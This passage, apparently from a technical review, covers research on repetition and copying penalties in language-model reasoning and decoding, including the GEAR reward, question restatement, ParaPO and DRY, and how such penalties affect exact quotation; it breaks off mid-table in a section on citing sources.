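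They combined the repetition penalty with rewards for partial solutions and for format, so their results don't show how much the penalty itself contributed. Compared with rewarding only fully correct answers, the combination raised accuracy on graph problems from 49.2% to 51.1% and cut the average response from 11,910 tokens to 7,931.

The reinforcement learning stage as a whole lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 30.6% to 23.6%. The penalty may not have contributed to this drop, since training limited responses to 8,192 tokens and the model had previously used almost 13,000 on those problems.

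The Lempel-Ziv penalty is less selective. When a model restates an equation, every token continues a match, just as in a loop. With greedy decoding, the model still copies the equation correctly if each token's original logit is at least 2.7 points above that of any unused token. The required margin is smaller over symbols that already occur nearby. If the correct symbol is a plus sign and the last minus sign was 100 tokens back, the penalty narrows the gap between them by about 1.1 points, which could change the sign if the model was already unsure. The stable benchmark scores suggest that such errors are rare. Ginart and colleagues do expect worse results when a user explicitly asks for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times.

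None of these methods detects a model repeating an idea in new words. The rule in *NPG-Muse* would miss the student that kept reaching the same contradiction, and so would the Lempel-Ziv penalty if each attempt ran to more than about 550 tokens. Penalising exact repetition might even encourage rewording, because a model rewarded for length can still pad its output that way. Neither Yeo and colleagues nor Rui and colleagues report checking for this.

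Duan and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's internal activity instead of its wording. They track the shift in activity that accompanies a surge of sentences beginning with words such as "But" and "Wait", and predict a statement loop when the accumulated shift is large enough. The predictions were accurate across several models. Software could use them to stop a trace or restart it from an earlier point, without penalizing any words in traces that are going well.

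## Should a reasoning model copy from its prompt?

A reasoning model given a long document often copies whole passages into its trace before it starts reasoning. Copying the relevant passages seems to help, while heavy copying of other text tends to accompany wrong answers. In the main experiment on this, Fang and colleagues found that a penalty on copying irrelevant text improved accuracy when combined with a reward for copying the evidence, but reduced accuracy without that reward.

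### How much reasoning models copy

The researchers tested seven models on long arithmetic problems from the generator in *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The generator builds a network of quantities, such as the numbers of animals in different zoos, in which some quantities determine others. It picks one quantity as the question and counts the arithmetic operations needed to reach it. The problems in these tests needed 10 to 20. The generator then adds irrelevant quantities that depend on the relevant ones but never influence them. A statement such as "North Zoo has twice as many owls as South Zoo has penguins" may be needed to solve one problem but not another.

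Zhou and colleagues found that search software could easily pick out the relevant passages in an older benchmark, but not in theirs. Because a program generates their benchmark's problems, researchers can tell exactly which statements matter and check whether a model copied the right ones.

With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the 3-gram overlap rate of the traces ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The rate rose with prompt length in every model. When prompts grew to 64,000 tokens, it rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

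Part of this growth would occur even if the trace stayed the same, because a longer prompt contains more distinct 3-grams to match. The generator also builds its sentences from templates, so a model can hardly mention "the number of penguins in South Zoo" without matching several 3-grams. The 10-gram rate is less affected, and for Qwen3.5-9B it reached 52.7% at 64,000 tokens.

### Heavy copying and wrong answers

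Fang and colleagues looked most closely at DeepSeek-V3.2 with 64,000-token prompts. This table combines their results for problems of every difficulty, with overlap measured in 10-grams:

| Overlap rate | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% |
| 0.6 or more | 16 | 0% |

Accuracy collapsed when the level of copying exceeded 0.4. Below that level, answers with more copying were right more often, so these figures aren't evidence that less copying is always better. Heavy copying was fairly rare, occurring in 121 of 1,050 answers. If those answers had been right as often as the rest, the model's overall accuracy would have risen from 56% to 62%. Avoiding heavy copying could therefore gain this model roughly six percentage points at most, even if copying caused the whole difference.

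Copying may not have caused much of the lower accuracy in traces that copy heavily. A model that is already failing to find the statements it needs may go back and transcribe the prompt. Traces with a prompt overlap below 0.4 averaged about 21,000 tokens, while those with the most copying averaged over 58,000. In the two smallest Qwen models, most of the traces with heavy copying ran out of space before reaching an answer. Those traces count as wrong whatever made them so long.

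Harder problems could also lead to both more copying and more errors. To test this, the researchers grouped the problems by number of operations and found the same sharp drop in accuracy in every group. On 10-operation problems, accuracy was 68.8% when overlap was 0.2 to 0.4 and 6.2% when it was 0.4 to 0.6. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the number of operations doesn't capture everything that makes a problem hard. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that 17 of 18 models did worse on one set of problems when they had to work backwards from a total to one of its parts.

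### What a model copies

The overlap rate treats a copied clue and a copied distraction alike. To separate them, Fang and colleagues divided each prompt into the evidence needed for the answer and everything else, and calculated a grounding ratio:

grounding ratio = overlap with the evidence ÷ overlap with the irrelevant text

Both overlaps use 10-grams. Suppose two traces each contain 1,000 10-grams, of which 200 match the prompt, so the overall overlap is 0.2 in both. In the first trace, 150 match the evidence and 50 match irrelevant text, for a ratio of 3. In the second, 50 match the evidence and 150 match irrelevant text, for a ratio of 0.33.

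DeepSeek-V3.2's correct answers had markedly higher ratios than its wrong ones, with more copied evidence and less copied irrelevant text. Correct answers also had markedly higher ratios in five of the other six models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little that the ratio was less informative. In 94% of its traces, the overlap was below 0.2.

Successful traces copied more of the evidence than unsuccessful ones, which is a good reason not to penalise all copying. But the ratio doesn't show that copying the evidence made the answers right, because a model that has worked out which statements matter will tend both to write them down and to solve the problem. To test whether changing what a model copies changes its accuracy, the researchers had to train models to copy differently.

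### The GEAR reward

Their reward for reinforcement learning, called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), is

R = A + α · O_evidence − β · O_irrelevant

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two overlap rates apply to the reasoning trace, and the penalty excludes any n-gram that occurs in both the evidence and the irrelevant text. The main experiments used α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and 3-gram overlap.

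A correct trace with an overlap of 0.1 with the evidence and 0.4 with irrelevant text earns a reward of 1 + 0.01 − 0.12, or 0.89. If those overlaps were 0.3 and 0.1, it would earn 1.00. A correct answer always earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so copying evidence can't make up for a wrong answer. If the check on the answer is reliable, this avoids the problem with a plain overlap penalty, under which a less accurate answer could score higher.

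*LongRLVR* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model little about finding evidence, and less as the task gets more complex. If an answer depends on five facts, for instance, a model that learns to find four of them instead of three may still earn nothing. *LongRLVR* therefore adds a reward for identifying the right parts of the document. This reward doesn't depend on how many words the model copies from those parts.

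Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems with prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They then tested the models on benchmarks that were not part of the training. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Reward used in training | Ruler | LongBench-v2 | BrowseComp-LC | GraphWalks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.4 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 85.0 | 68.7 |
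| Accuracy only | 91.5 | 55.9 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 78.5 |
| Accuracy and evidence reward | 87.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Accuracy and penalty | 87.0 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| All three (GEAR) | 96.4 | 58.6 | 79.1 | 90.9 | 81.3 |

Ruler tests retrieval from long texts, and LongBench-v2 covers a range of tasks on long documents. In BrowseComp-LC, the model must combine information from long web documents, and in GraphWalks, it must follow paths through a network described in text.

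Most of the improvement over the original model came from rewarding correct answers, and GEAR added another 2.8 points. Adding only the evidence reward or only the penalty lowered the average by at least five points, and on GraphWalks both versions did worse than the original model.

### Why each part fails without the other

The researchers explain the failure of the evidence reward as indiscriminate copying: a model that copies everything also copies the evidence. Their measurements on a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, partly support this. Overlap here uses 3-grams and covers the whole prompt, and trace lengths are in tokens:

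| Reward used in training | Ruler: overlap | Ruler: trace length | LongBench-v2: overlap | LongBench-v2: trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.9% | 4,290 | 24.9% | 5,657 |
| Accuracy only | 35.7% | 2,808 | 27.2% | 4,677 |
| Accuracy and evidence reward | 36.6% | 5,727 | 28.5% | 6,833 |
| All three (GEAR) | 27.0% | 2,066 | 22.6% | 3,989 |

With the evidence reward, overlap on Ruler rose by only about one percentage point, but the traces doubled in length. The model therefore wrote roughly twice as much of both copied and uncopied text.

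However, copying the whole prompt would earn little of this reward, which depends on the share of the trace that matches the evidence. If the evidence is a twentieth of the prompt, a full copy scores only slightly above 0.05, apart from chance matches. Repeating the evidence several times would score far higher and would also make traces longer. The published results give only the total overlap after training, so they don't show whether the model copied the whole prompt or repeated the evidence, or whether GEAR raised the grounding ratio as it was designed to do.

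The penalty's failure is harder to explain. Fang and colleagues say that without a signal pointing the model towards the evidence, the penalty discourages all copying. But the formula exempts every n-gram found in the evidence, so a model could quote the evidence in full without being penalized.

One possible reason is that a model often has to examine a statement to determine whether it is relevant. To trace which quantities depend on which, it may write down several candidate statements and discard most. The penalty discourages writing down candidates that would be discarded, and a model that writes down fewer will miss some that it needed.

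The reward gives the whole trace a single score, so a penalty for twenty useless quotations also discourages two useful ones in the same trace. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, training with a single score for each answer favoured 75.5% of the informative, supported sentences that models had written themselves, but also 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the empty ones. A small reward for using the evidence could offset the penalty's effect on useful quotations by favouring traces that keep them.

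The experiment did not test a penalty on all copying from the prompt, including evidence. Such a penalty would probably do more harm because it would also penalize useful quotations, but this is an inference. The result for the penalty alone also comes from one model at one prompt length.

### How reliable is the improvement?

GEAR had the highest average score for all three models, both with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and on the full benchmarks, whose prompts run to 128,000 tokens. Its advantage over the accuracy reward was larger on the longer prompts:

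| Model | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.8 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.5 | +2.1 |

Fang and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no margins of error. The six comparisons are also not fully independent, because each model appears in two of them. Using the evidence reward without the penalty lowered the average in all six, by 1.7 to 8.3 points, so its failure is better established than most of the other results.

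The benefit of GEAR depends on its settings. Rewarding accuracy alone gave Qwen3.5-9B an average of 78.5. GEAR scored practically the same with α and β both at 0.1 (78.4) or both at 0.3 (78.6), but reached 80.5 with α at 0.1 and β at 0.5. The penalty apparently needs to be several times as strong as the evidence reward, although differences this small could change with another training run.

The length of the n-grams mattered less. The average was 81.3 with 3-grams, 80.0 with 5-grams and 79.8 with 10-grams. The researchers think shorter n-grams work better because more of the trace matches them, which gives the model more feedback. But shorter n-grams are less precise and may penalise a phrase the model would have used anyway.

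GEAR also produced shorter traces than training on accuracy alone, by 26% on Ruler and 15% on LongBench-v2. In one Ruler task, the model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. The original model copied the list until it ran out of space, with an overlap of 97.6%. After training on accuracy alone, the model stopped copying the list but got stuck repeating one word. The GEAR model described a procedure for counting the words and gave the right answer after 2,920 tokens. Some of GEAR's accuracy gain may therefore come from finishing more often rather than from reasoning better about the evidence.

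#### Who marks the evidence?

GEAR requires every training example to have its evidence marked. For artificial problems, the generator supplies this information. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues worked in reverse:

1. They divided a document into passages of 1,024 characters and picked one to three at random.
2. A language model wrote a question that those passages answer, with a short answer and exact quotations to support it.
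3. A model answered the question again using only the chosen passages, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

This procedure is cheap and needs no human annotators, but it limits the training questions to those whose answer is a number or a name and whose evidence appears in at most three short passages. The check also shows only that the chosen passages are enough to answer the question. Another part of the document may state the same fact in different words or add an important exception, and the penalty would still treat that part as irrelevant.

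That could matter for a contract in which one clause sets the notice period and a later clause changes it for some tenants. If the question was based on the first clause, training would discourage the model from quoting the second.

### Quoting evidence before reasoning

Other developers encourage reasoning models to quote. The instructions in *LongR* (2026), a training method for long documents, allow the model to quote exact snippets while it reasons. *REFACT* (2026) trains models to restate cited facts selectively. With this training, models answered questions about long documents better and with much shorter traces than the same models without it. So quoting from the prompt doesn't have to make reasoning longer if the model chooses its quotations well.

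Anthropic's current guide for people who use its models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts of a long document before starting the task. Anthropic says this helps the model focus on the relevant content, but the guide doesn't give measurements to support this.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They had a model recite the relevant evidence from a long prompt, then gave it a new prompt containing only the recited evidence and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of unrelated essays, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions about documents.

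Most of Mistral's improvement probably came from removing the essays rather than from copying the evidence. The same researchers found that long prompts reduce accuracy even when a model can find everything it needs. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 questions, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the essays with blank space or prevented the model from attending to the padding.

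But reciting the evidence also raised Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% on problems with no padding, so shortening the prompt doesn't explain the whole benefit.

These results suggest another explanation for the link between heavy copying and wrong answers. Copied text lengthens the context, which can reduce accuracy whatever the context contains. If so, 30,000 tokens of original but useless reasoning might do as much harm as 30,000 tokens of copied text, and a penalty on copying would address only the copied text.

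### Restating the question

Reasoning models also copy the question, often in the first lines of the trace. Several experiments suggest that this copying helps.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tests giving models the whole prompt twice. A language model reads from left to right, so it can't use later words when it processes earlier ones. If a list of options comes before the question, the model processes the options before it has read the question. The second copy lets it process them again with the question already in its context.

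In tests of seven models on ten tasks without step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about three or four significant improvements and as many significant declines. The largest gain cited was on a task designed to show the effect, giving the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated words.

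When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the advantage of repeating the prompt nearly disappeared, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. They expected this, because reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. If they are right, restating the question helps a reasoning model about as much as a second copy of the prompt does, and a penalty on restating it could remove that benefit.

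The experiment is only indirect evidence for this. The researchers supplied the second copy, so the models weren't choosing what to copy, and nobody penalised them for copying. Step-by-step reasoning could also make the second copy unnecessary in another way, such as by letting the model look back at the original question whenever it needs to.

The benefit may also be smaller and less consistent than the count of wins suggests. In *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), repeating the prompt raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from 66.9% to 68.5% on seven tests. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. As with copied evidence, repeating a well-chosen part of the prompt worked about as well as repeating all of it. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that a small add-on network estimated to be least predictable for the model gave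 an average of 68.3% and avoided the drop on MMLU.

#### Adding and removing the restatement

In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three open reasoning models began their reasoning traces by restating the question in 71–86% of their solutions to school mathematics problems. For one model, 63.8% of solutions with a restatement were correct, compared with 57.2% of those without, but the two groups of problems may not have been equally hard.

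They then tested this more directly by taking failed solutions without a restatement, cutting each one off halfway, and letting the model continue. In one version, they first inserted a phrase saying that the model needed to look back at the question. This raised the share of problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved from 15.9% to 26.2%. Qwen3-8B improved from 21.3% to 29.3%, but a version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning training didn't improve.

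The inserted phrase doesn't itself repeat the question. The researchers saw models return to the original quantities after it, but the phrase may also have worked by interrupting a mistaken line of thought. A control with a neutral interruption, such as "let me think again", would help separate these two effects.

Their training experiment comes closer to showing what a penalty on restatement might do. They started with correct solutions written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and made two versions of the training data. In one, the solutions opened by restating the question, and in the other they did not. They trained three models on each version, with these results on two sets of mathematics problems:

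| Model | GSM8K, without restatement | GSM8K, with | MathQA, without restatement | MathQA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.8% | 94.2% | 47.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 93.1% | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.5% | 78.2% | 31.4% | 34.8% |

Models trained with the restatement did better in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the difference nearly disappears when answers are matched more flexibly (79.7% with the restatement and 79.5% without).

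The two sets of training data may differ in more than the opening lines. Hao and colleagues describe adding a short restatement, but they also instructed gpt-oss-120B to repeat the question or its key parts several times throughout the solution. The solutions with restatements averaged 175 tokens, compared with 136 for the others, so the models trained on them also learned from longer examples.

A penalty on all overlap with the prompt would discourage models from restating the question, and GEAR might do so slightly. Fang and colleagues count everything outside the marked evidence as irrelevant, which would include the question unless the annotations cover it. With a long document, restating a 30-token question once in a 4,000-token trace would reduce the reward by only about 0.002. With a short mathematics problem, where the question is the whole prompt and the trace may be only 175 tokens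 long, the same restatement would reduce the reward by about 0.05.

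## Do the penalties discourage legitimate quotation?

Some text is correct only in its exact wording. A lawyer who asks for a clause wants it verbatim, and a programmer can't replace a function's name with a synonym. People's names, reference numbers, web addresses and anything inside quotation marks must also be exact. A penalty that counts the prompt makes a model less likely to reproduce any of these that appear in it.

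No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately a model quotes a supplied document with and without a penalty on copied or repeated text. The nearest evidence is mixed. A mild penalty in a translation system removed about half of the wrongly copied words and very few of the correctly copied ones. But training a model to paraphrase text it had memorised left it almost unable to recite famous passages.

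### Why exact strings are fragile

One wrong token makes a web address wrong, so small changes in probability compound over its length. Suppose an address has 20 tokens, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, and the software samples from the model's probabilities. The address comes out right 82% of the time. If a penalty lowers the logit of each correct token by 1 relative to the alternatives, each token's probability falls to 0.973 and the success rate falls to 58%. Greedy decoding would still produce the right address every time, because the correct token remains the most probable at each step.

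N-gram blocking is harsher, since it overrides even a model that is certain. Suppose a model is writing a program with a function called `get_user_id`, which the tokeniser splits into "get", "_user" and "_id". The program needs the name twice, once to define the function and once to call it:

- Intended call: `print(get_user_id("Ana"))`
- Possible call under a 3-gram block: `print(get_user_name("Ana"))`

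The model can define the function `get_user_id` normally. When it later calls the function, it writes "get" and "_user", but the software forbids "_id" because that token already followed the same two tokens in the definition. The program then calls a function that doesn't exist.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that blocking lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 92.1% to 81.2%, while a repetition penalty lowered it to 88.4%. These problems don't ask for quotations, but their solutions reuse numbers and phrases.

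### A copying penalty in translation

Translators copy some words unchanged, mostly names. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, studied an English-to-German system that copied too much. It was built from mBART, a model first trained to restore damaged text. That task required copying about 65% of the tokens, whereas translation requires copying fewer than 10%.

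Their remedy multiplies the probability of every token in the source sentence, except punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, by a constant, α, which they set to 0.7. At a single step, a translation overtakes a copied word only if it was already at least 70% as probable. A copied name with a probability of 0.6 still ranks above an alternative at 0.3, but a copied word at 0.45 falls below an alternative at 0.40.

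The table gives copied words as a share of all words in the output. A copied word counts as wrong if the human translation doesn't contain it.

| | All copied words | Of these, wrong | Copied names | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 8.5% | – | 5.7% | – |
| Without the penalty | 10.8% | 27.6% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| With the penalty | 9.2% | 16.8% | 6.3% | 15.1% |

From these figures, wrongly copied names fell from about 2.0% of the output to 1.0%, while correctly copied names fell only from about 5.5% to 5.3%. The system was evidently much more confident when copying was correct, so a mild penalty could separate the two cases fairly well. Translation quality rose slightly, from 29.4 to 29.6 on BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with the human one.

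The best setting depended on the text. Liu and colleagues also trained a German-to-English system on medical documents and tested it on other subjects. On texts about information technology, an α of 1.2, which rewards copying, raised BLEU from 29.8 to 31.5. They suggest that such texts contain more words that should stay as they are. A developer who chose α on news articles would have discouraged copying in these texts, where encouraging it helped.

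This experiment is old and used small models. Translation is also an easier case for a copying penalty than quotation, because most source words don't belong in a German sentence, while every word of a quotation must come from the source. Even a small drop in the accuracy of copying each word would put errors in many long quotations.

### ParaPO: training against memorised text

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, wanted to stop models from reproducing their training data unprompted. Their method trains a model to prefer a paraphrase of a memorised passage to the passage itself. To build the training data, they

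1. gave the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and let it write the next 32;
2. kept the 16,000 passages where its continuation came closest to the real one;
3. had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, paraphrase each passage.

They then applied direct preference optimization, the method that Long and colleagues used to encourage copying. For a memorised passage x and its paraphrase y, the loss is

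L = −log σ(β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β · log[π(x)/π₀(x)])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The loss starts at about 0.69 and falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

These are the results for two models before and after training:

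| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages reproduced | 33.4% → 21.6% | 35.3% → 29.5% |
| Book passages reproduced | 15.6% → 1.6% | 1.8% → 0.6% |
| Copied 11-grams in creative writing | 17.3% → 12.9% | 15.1% → 10.2% |
| Famous passages recited on request | 26.5% → 1.5% | 31.0% → 12.5% |

For the last row, Chen and colleagues asked for a named poem or the opening of a named book, all in the public domain. They counted a recitation as a success if its overlap with the first 50 words of the original was more than half, so the successes may contain mistakes.

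The Llama model lost almost all of its ability to recite, while its unwanted copying from the web and in creative writing fell by a much smaller proportion. One likely reason is that the training pairs are passages with no user request attached, so nothing in them distinguishes requested quotations from unwanted ones.

Other methods preserved more recitation but were less effective at reducing copying overall. Training Llama to unlearn a set of books eliminated copying from those books and left recitation at 17.0%, but hardly changed copying in creative writing. Applying ParaPO to random passages instead of memorised ones left recitation at 15.5% and reduced book copying only to 12.6%.

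ParaPO seems to affect long runs of copied text most. After ParaPO, the share of 11-grams in creative writing that also occurred in a large training corpus fell in every model, while the share of 5-grams hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorised text after writing a long stretch of it. If so, a quotation could begin correctly and go wrong later, and a reader could easily miss the error.

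#### A switch in the system prompt

To preserve quotation where it is wanted, Chen and colleagues trained another version in which the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, could turn copying on or off. Each training pair came with either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". Under "Yes", they reversed the pair, so the model learned to prefer the original passage. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's general abilities.

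They tested this on Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness:

| Version | Web passages reproduced | Copied 11-grams, creative writing | Famous passages recited | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 32.8 |
| ParaPO, no switch | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 32.6 |
| Switch at "Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% | 34.8 |
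| Switch at "No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 23.9 |

With the switch set to "Yes", which permits recitation, the model recites almost as well as it did before training, so the training did not erase the passages. But its creative writing also contains as much copied text as before. The developer has to choose in advance between good recitation and less unwanted copying, and a user who asks for an original speech that quotes Lincoln needs both. The "No" setting also made the model noticeably less helpful.

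Training mattered for the switch to work. Simply telling the original Tulu model not to reproduce its training data reduced copying in creative writing only from 8.7% to 8.4%, but reduced recitation from 28.0% to 17.3%.

ParaPO is relevant to quoting from a prompt only by analogy. The recitation test required the model to produce a passage from memory, whereas a model given the passage in its prompt can copy it with induction heads, which ParaPO doesn't target. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models could still copy a supplied passage. The risk that they can't is probably greatest for famous texts, because the model has learned to avoid the same words it is asked to copy.

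Training can also encourage quotation. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trains models to quote from their training data so that software can check the quotations against a trusted collection of text. It measures success by the share of 25-character sequences in the output that also appear in that collection.

### How accurately models quote without a penalty

Strong current models quote supplied text very accurately when the instructions demand it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every medical claim. Some of the results:

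| Model | Quotations exact to the character | Exact or nearly exact | Claims fully supported by quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |

"Nearly exact" allows differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, or an ellipsis in the middle. None of the models had special training for the task.

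The last column shows a different problem, in which a quotation supports only part of a claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation it attached gave the dose and the purpose and omitted the timing. The missing evidence was usually in the same guideline sections. When another model searched those sections for further quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

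These answers needed more or better-chosen quotations. A penalty on overlap with the prompt would discourage the model from adding quotations, even if it still copied each one perfectly.

The wording of the instruction also seems to strongly affect how often models quote exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) had models extract parents' concerns from interview transcripts to help teachers write education plans. The instruction asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but didn't say that quotations must be exact. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted word for word 95.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 46.9%. GPT-5.4 did so about twice as often in Zhang and colleagues' test, which demanded exact wording. The two tests differ in language and subject, and the interview test had only ten transcripts, so the instruction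 may not explain all of the difference between GPT-5.4's results.

Measured quotation accuracy also depends on what counts as a match. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged whether answers broke professional codes of ethics and quoted the offending fragment each time. A strict search found only 62.3% of its 1,343 quotations in the answers. Of the rest, 288 differed only in formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 did not occur in the answer. Missing asterisks don't matter in a quotation from an essay, but they can change what a line of code does.

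### Protecting quotations from a penalty

The simplest way to protect legitimate quotation is to exclude the prompt from the penalty, which Hugging Face's library allows. This doesn't help when the model has to quote the same text twice.

#### Exempting or enforcing quoted text

Software could instead switch the penalty off inside quotations, provided it can tell where they begin and end. In GopherCite, a system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), the model indicates this by writing special markers around its claim, the title of its source and the quotation. It can write anything outside the quotation, but inside it the software rules out every token that wouldn't continue an unbroken run of text from the supplied documents.

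If the model has written "sixty days'" from the lease, for example, the only permitted next word is "written", unless "sixty days'" occurs elsewhere in the documents. This goes further than an exemption because it guarantees that the quoted words occur in the source, although the model can still quote the wrong clause. A developer could combine this constraint with a copying penalty on the rest of the answer, but that combination appears to be untested.

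The nearest equivalent during training is the GEAR reward, which exempts marked evidence, but Fang and colleagues didn't measure whether their models quoted exactly.

NovelAI, a service for writing fiction, exempts some tokens from its repetition penalty wherever they occur. Its *Repetition Penalty Whitelist* contains the ten digits, common punctuation, and words such as "the" and "not". The list could protect a reference number that the tokeniser splits into single digits, but it wouldn't protect an unusual surname. A separate penalty on repeated phrases still applies to the listed tokens. NovelAI doesn't report a test of the list.

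#### Sequence breakers

DRY, the method that Weidmann and colleagues evaluated, penalises a token only if it would continue a run that already occurs in the context. It is available in llama.cpp and other popular programs. If the last n tokens match an earlier run, the token that followed that run loses

λ · β^(n − L)

from its logit, provided n is at least L. The main experiments used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. Certain tokens, known as sequence breakers, end a match. By default they include line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks.

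Breakers protect formatting well, as they were designed to. Weidmann and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write tables and dialogues in which formatting symbols must recur. DRY penalised a necessary symbol at 28.4% of steps without breakers and at 1.2% with them.

DRY's sequence breakers give a quotation little protection. An opening quotation mark resets the match length to zero, but the count starts again with the first quoted word. Under DRY's formula, the first two tokens of a copied quotation are not penalized, but the third token's logit falls by 0.8, the sixth's by 4.3, and the eleventh's by about 70, which makes the eleventh practically impossible. In these experiments DRY looked back only 1,024 tokens, so it would not penalize a quotation from an earlier part of a long document, but a short lease would fall entirely within its range.

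Weidmann and colleagues' evaluation of DRY included 20 prompts that asked for exact copies. They report that DRY reduced the rate at which the model extended earlier runs of text, and they present this as an improvement. But an exact copy of a passage in the prompt consists almost entirely of such extensions, so a lower rate could equally mean that the model misquoted. They don't report how many of the copies were accurate. DRY left Llama-3-70B-Instruct's GSM8K score practically unchanged, at 92.0%, but those problems rarely require a long exact copy.

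#### Copying by software

The most reliable way to quote a passage exactly is to have software copy it from the source instead of having a language model generate it. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching research papers in which a small model marks the words in a retrieved passage that answer the question, and the software displays them unchanged. Decoding penalties can't affect the quotation because the model doesn't generate it.

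The remaining errors are in choosing which words to show. Recski and colleagues tested the system on 100 pairs of questions and passages, 53 of which contained nothing relevant. About 65% of the words it marked were relevant, and it found about 45% of the words it should have marked. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best general language model they tried, which was far larger. Both scores are low, partly because people can reasonably disagree about where the relevant text begins and ends. The researchers labelled the test passages themselves and couldn't properly measure how much annotators would agree.

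## Do the penalties lead models to hide their sources?

A model that can't copy a sentence may paraphrase it instead, and software that searches for matching text has trouble tracing a paraphrase. But if the model cites its source, a reader can still see where the information came from. A penalty on copying hides sources from readers only if it also leads the model to omit citations or cite the wrong documents.

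No published study seems to have trained a model with a context-overlap penalty and then measured whether its answers credit the right sources. The available evidence covers narrower questions: what happens when software blocks exact wording, how well matching tools detect reworded text, and how easily people can check a paraphrase.

### A quotation and two paraphrases

Suppose the prompt contains a document titled "Blood Pressure Trial Final Report", which includes the sentence "The trial found that the drug lowered blood pressure in mice but had no effect in patients." A user asks whether the drug works. The model could answer in any of these ways, with each word again counting as a token:

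| Answer | 3-gram overlap with the prompt | Longest run shared with the sentence | Source named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug lowered blood pressure in mice but had no effect in patients" (Blood Pressure Trial Final Report) | 0.88 | 13 words | Yes |
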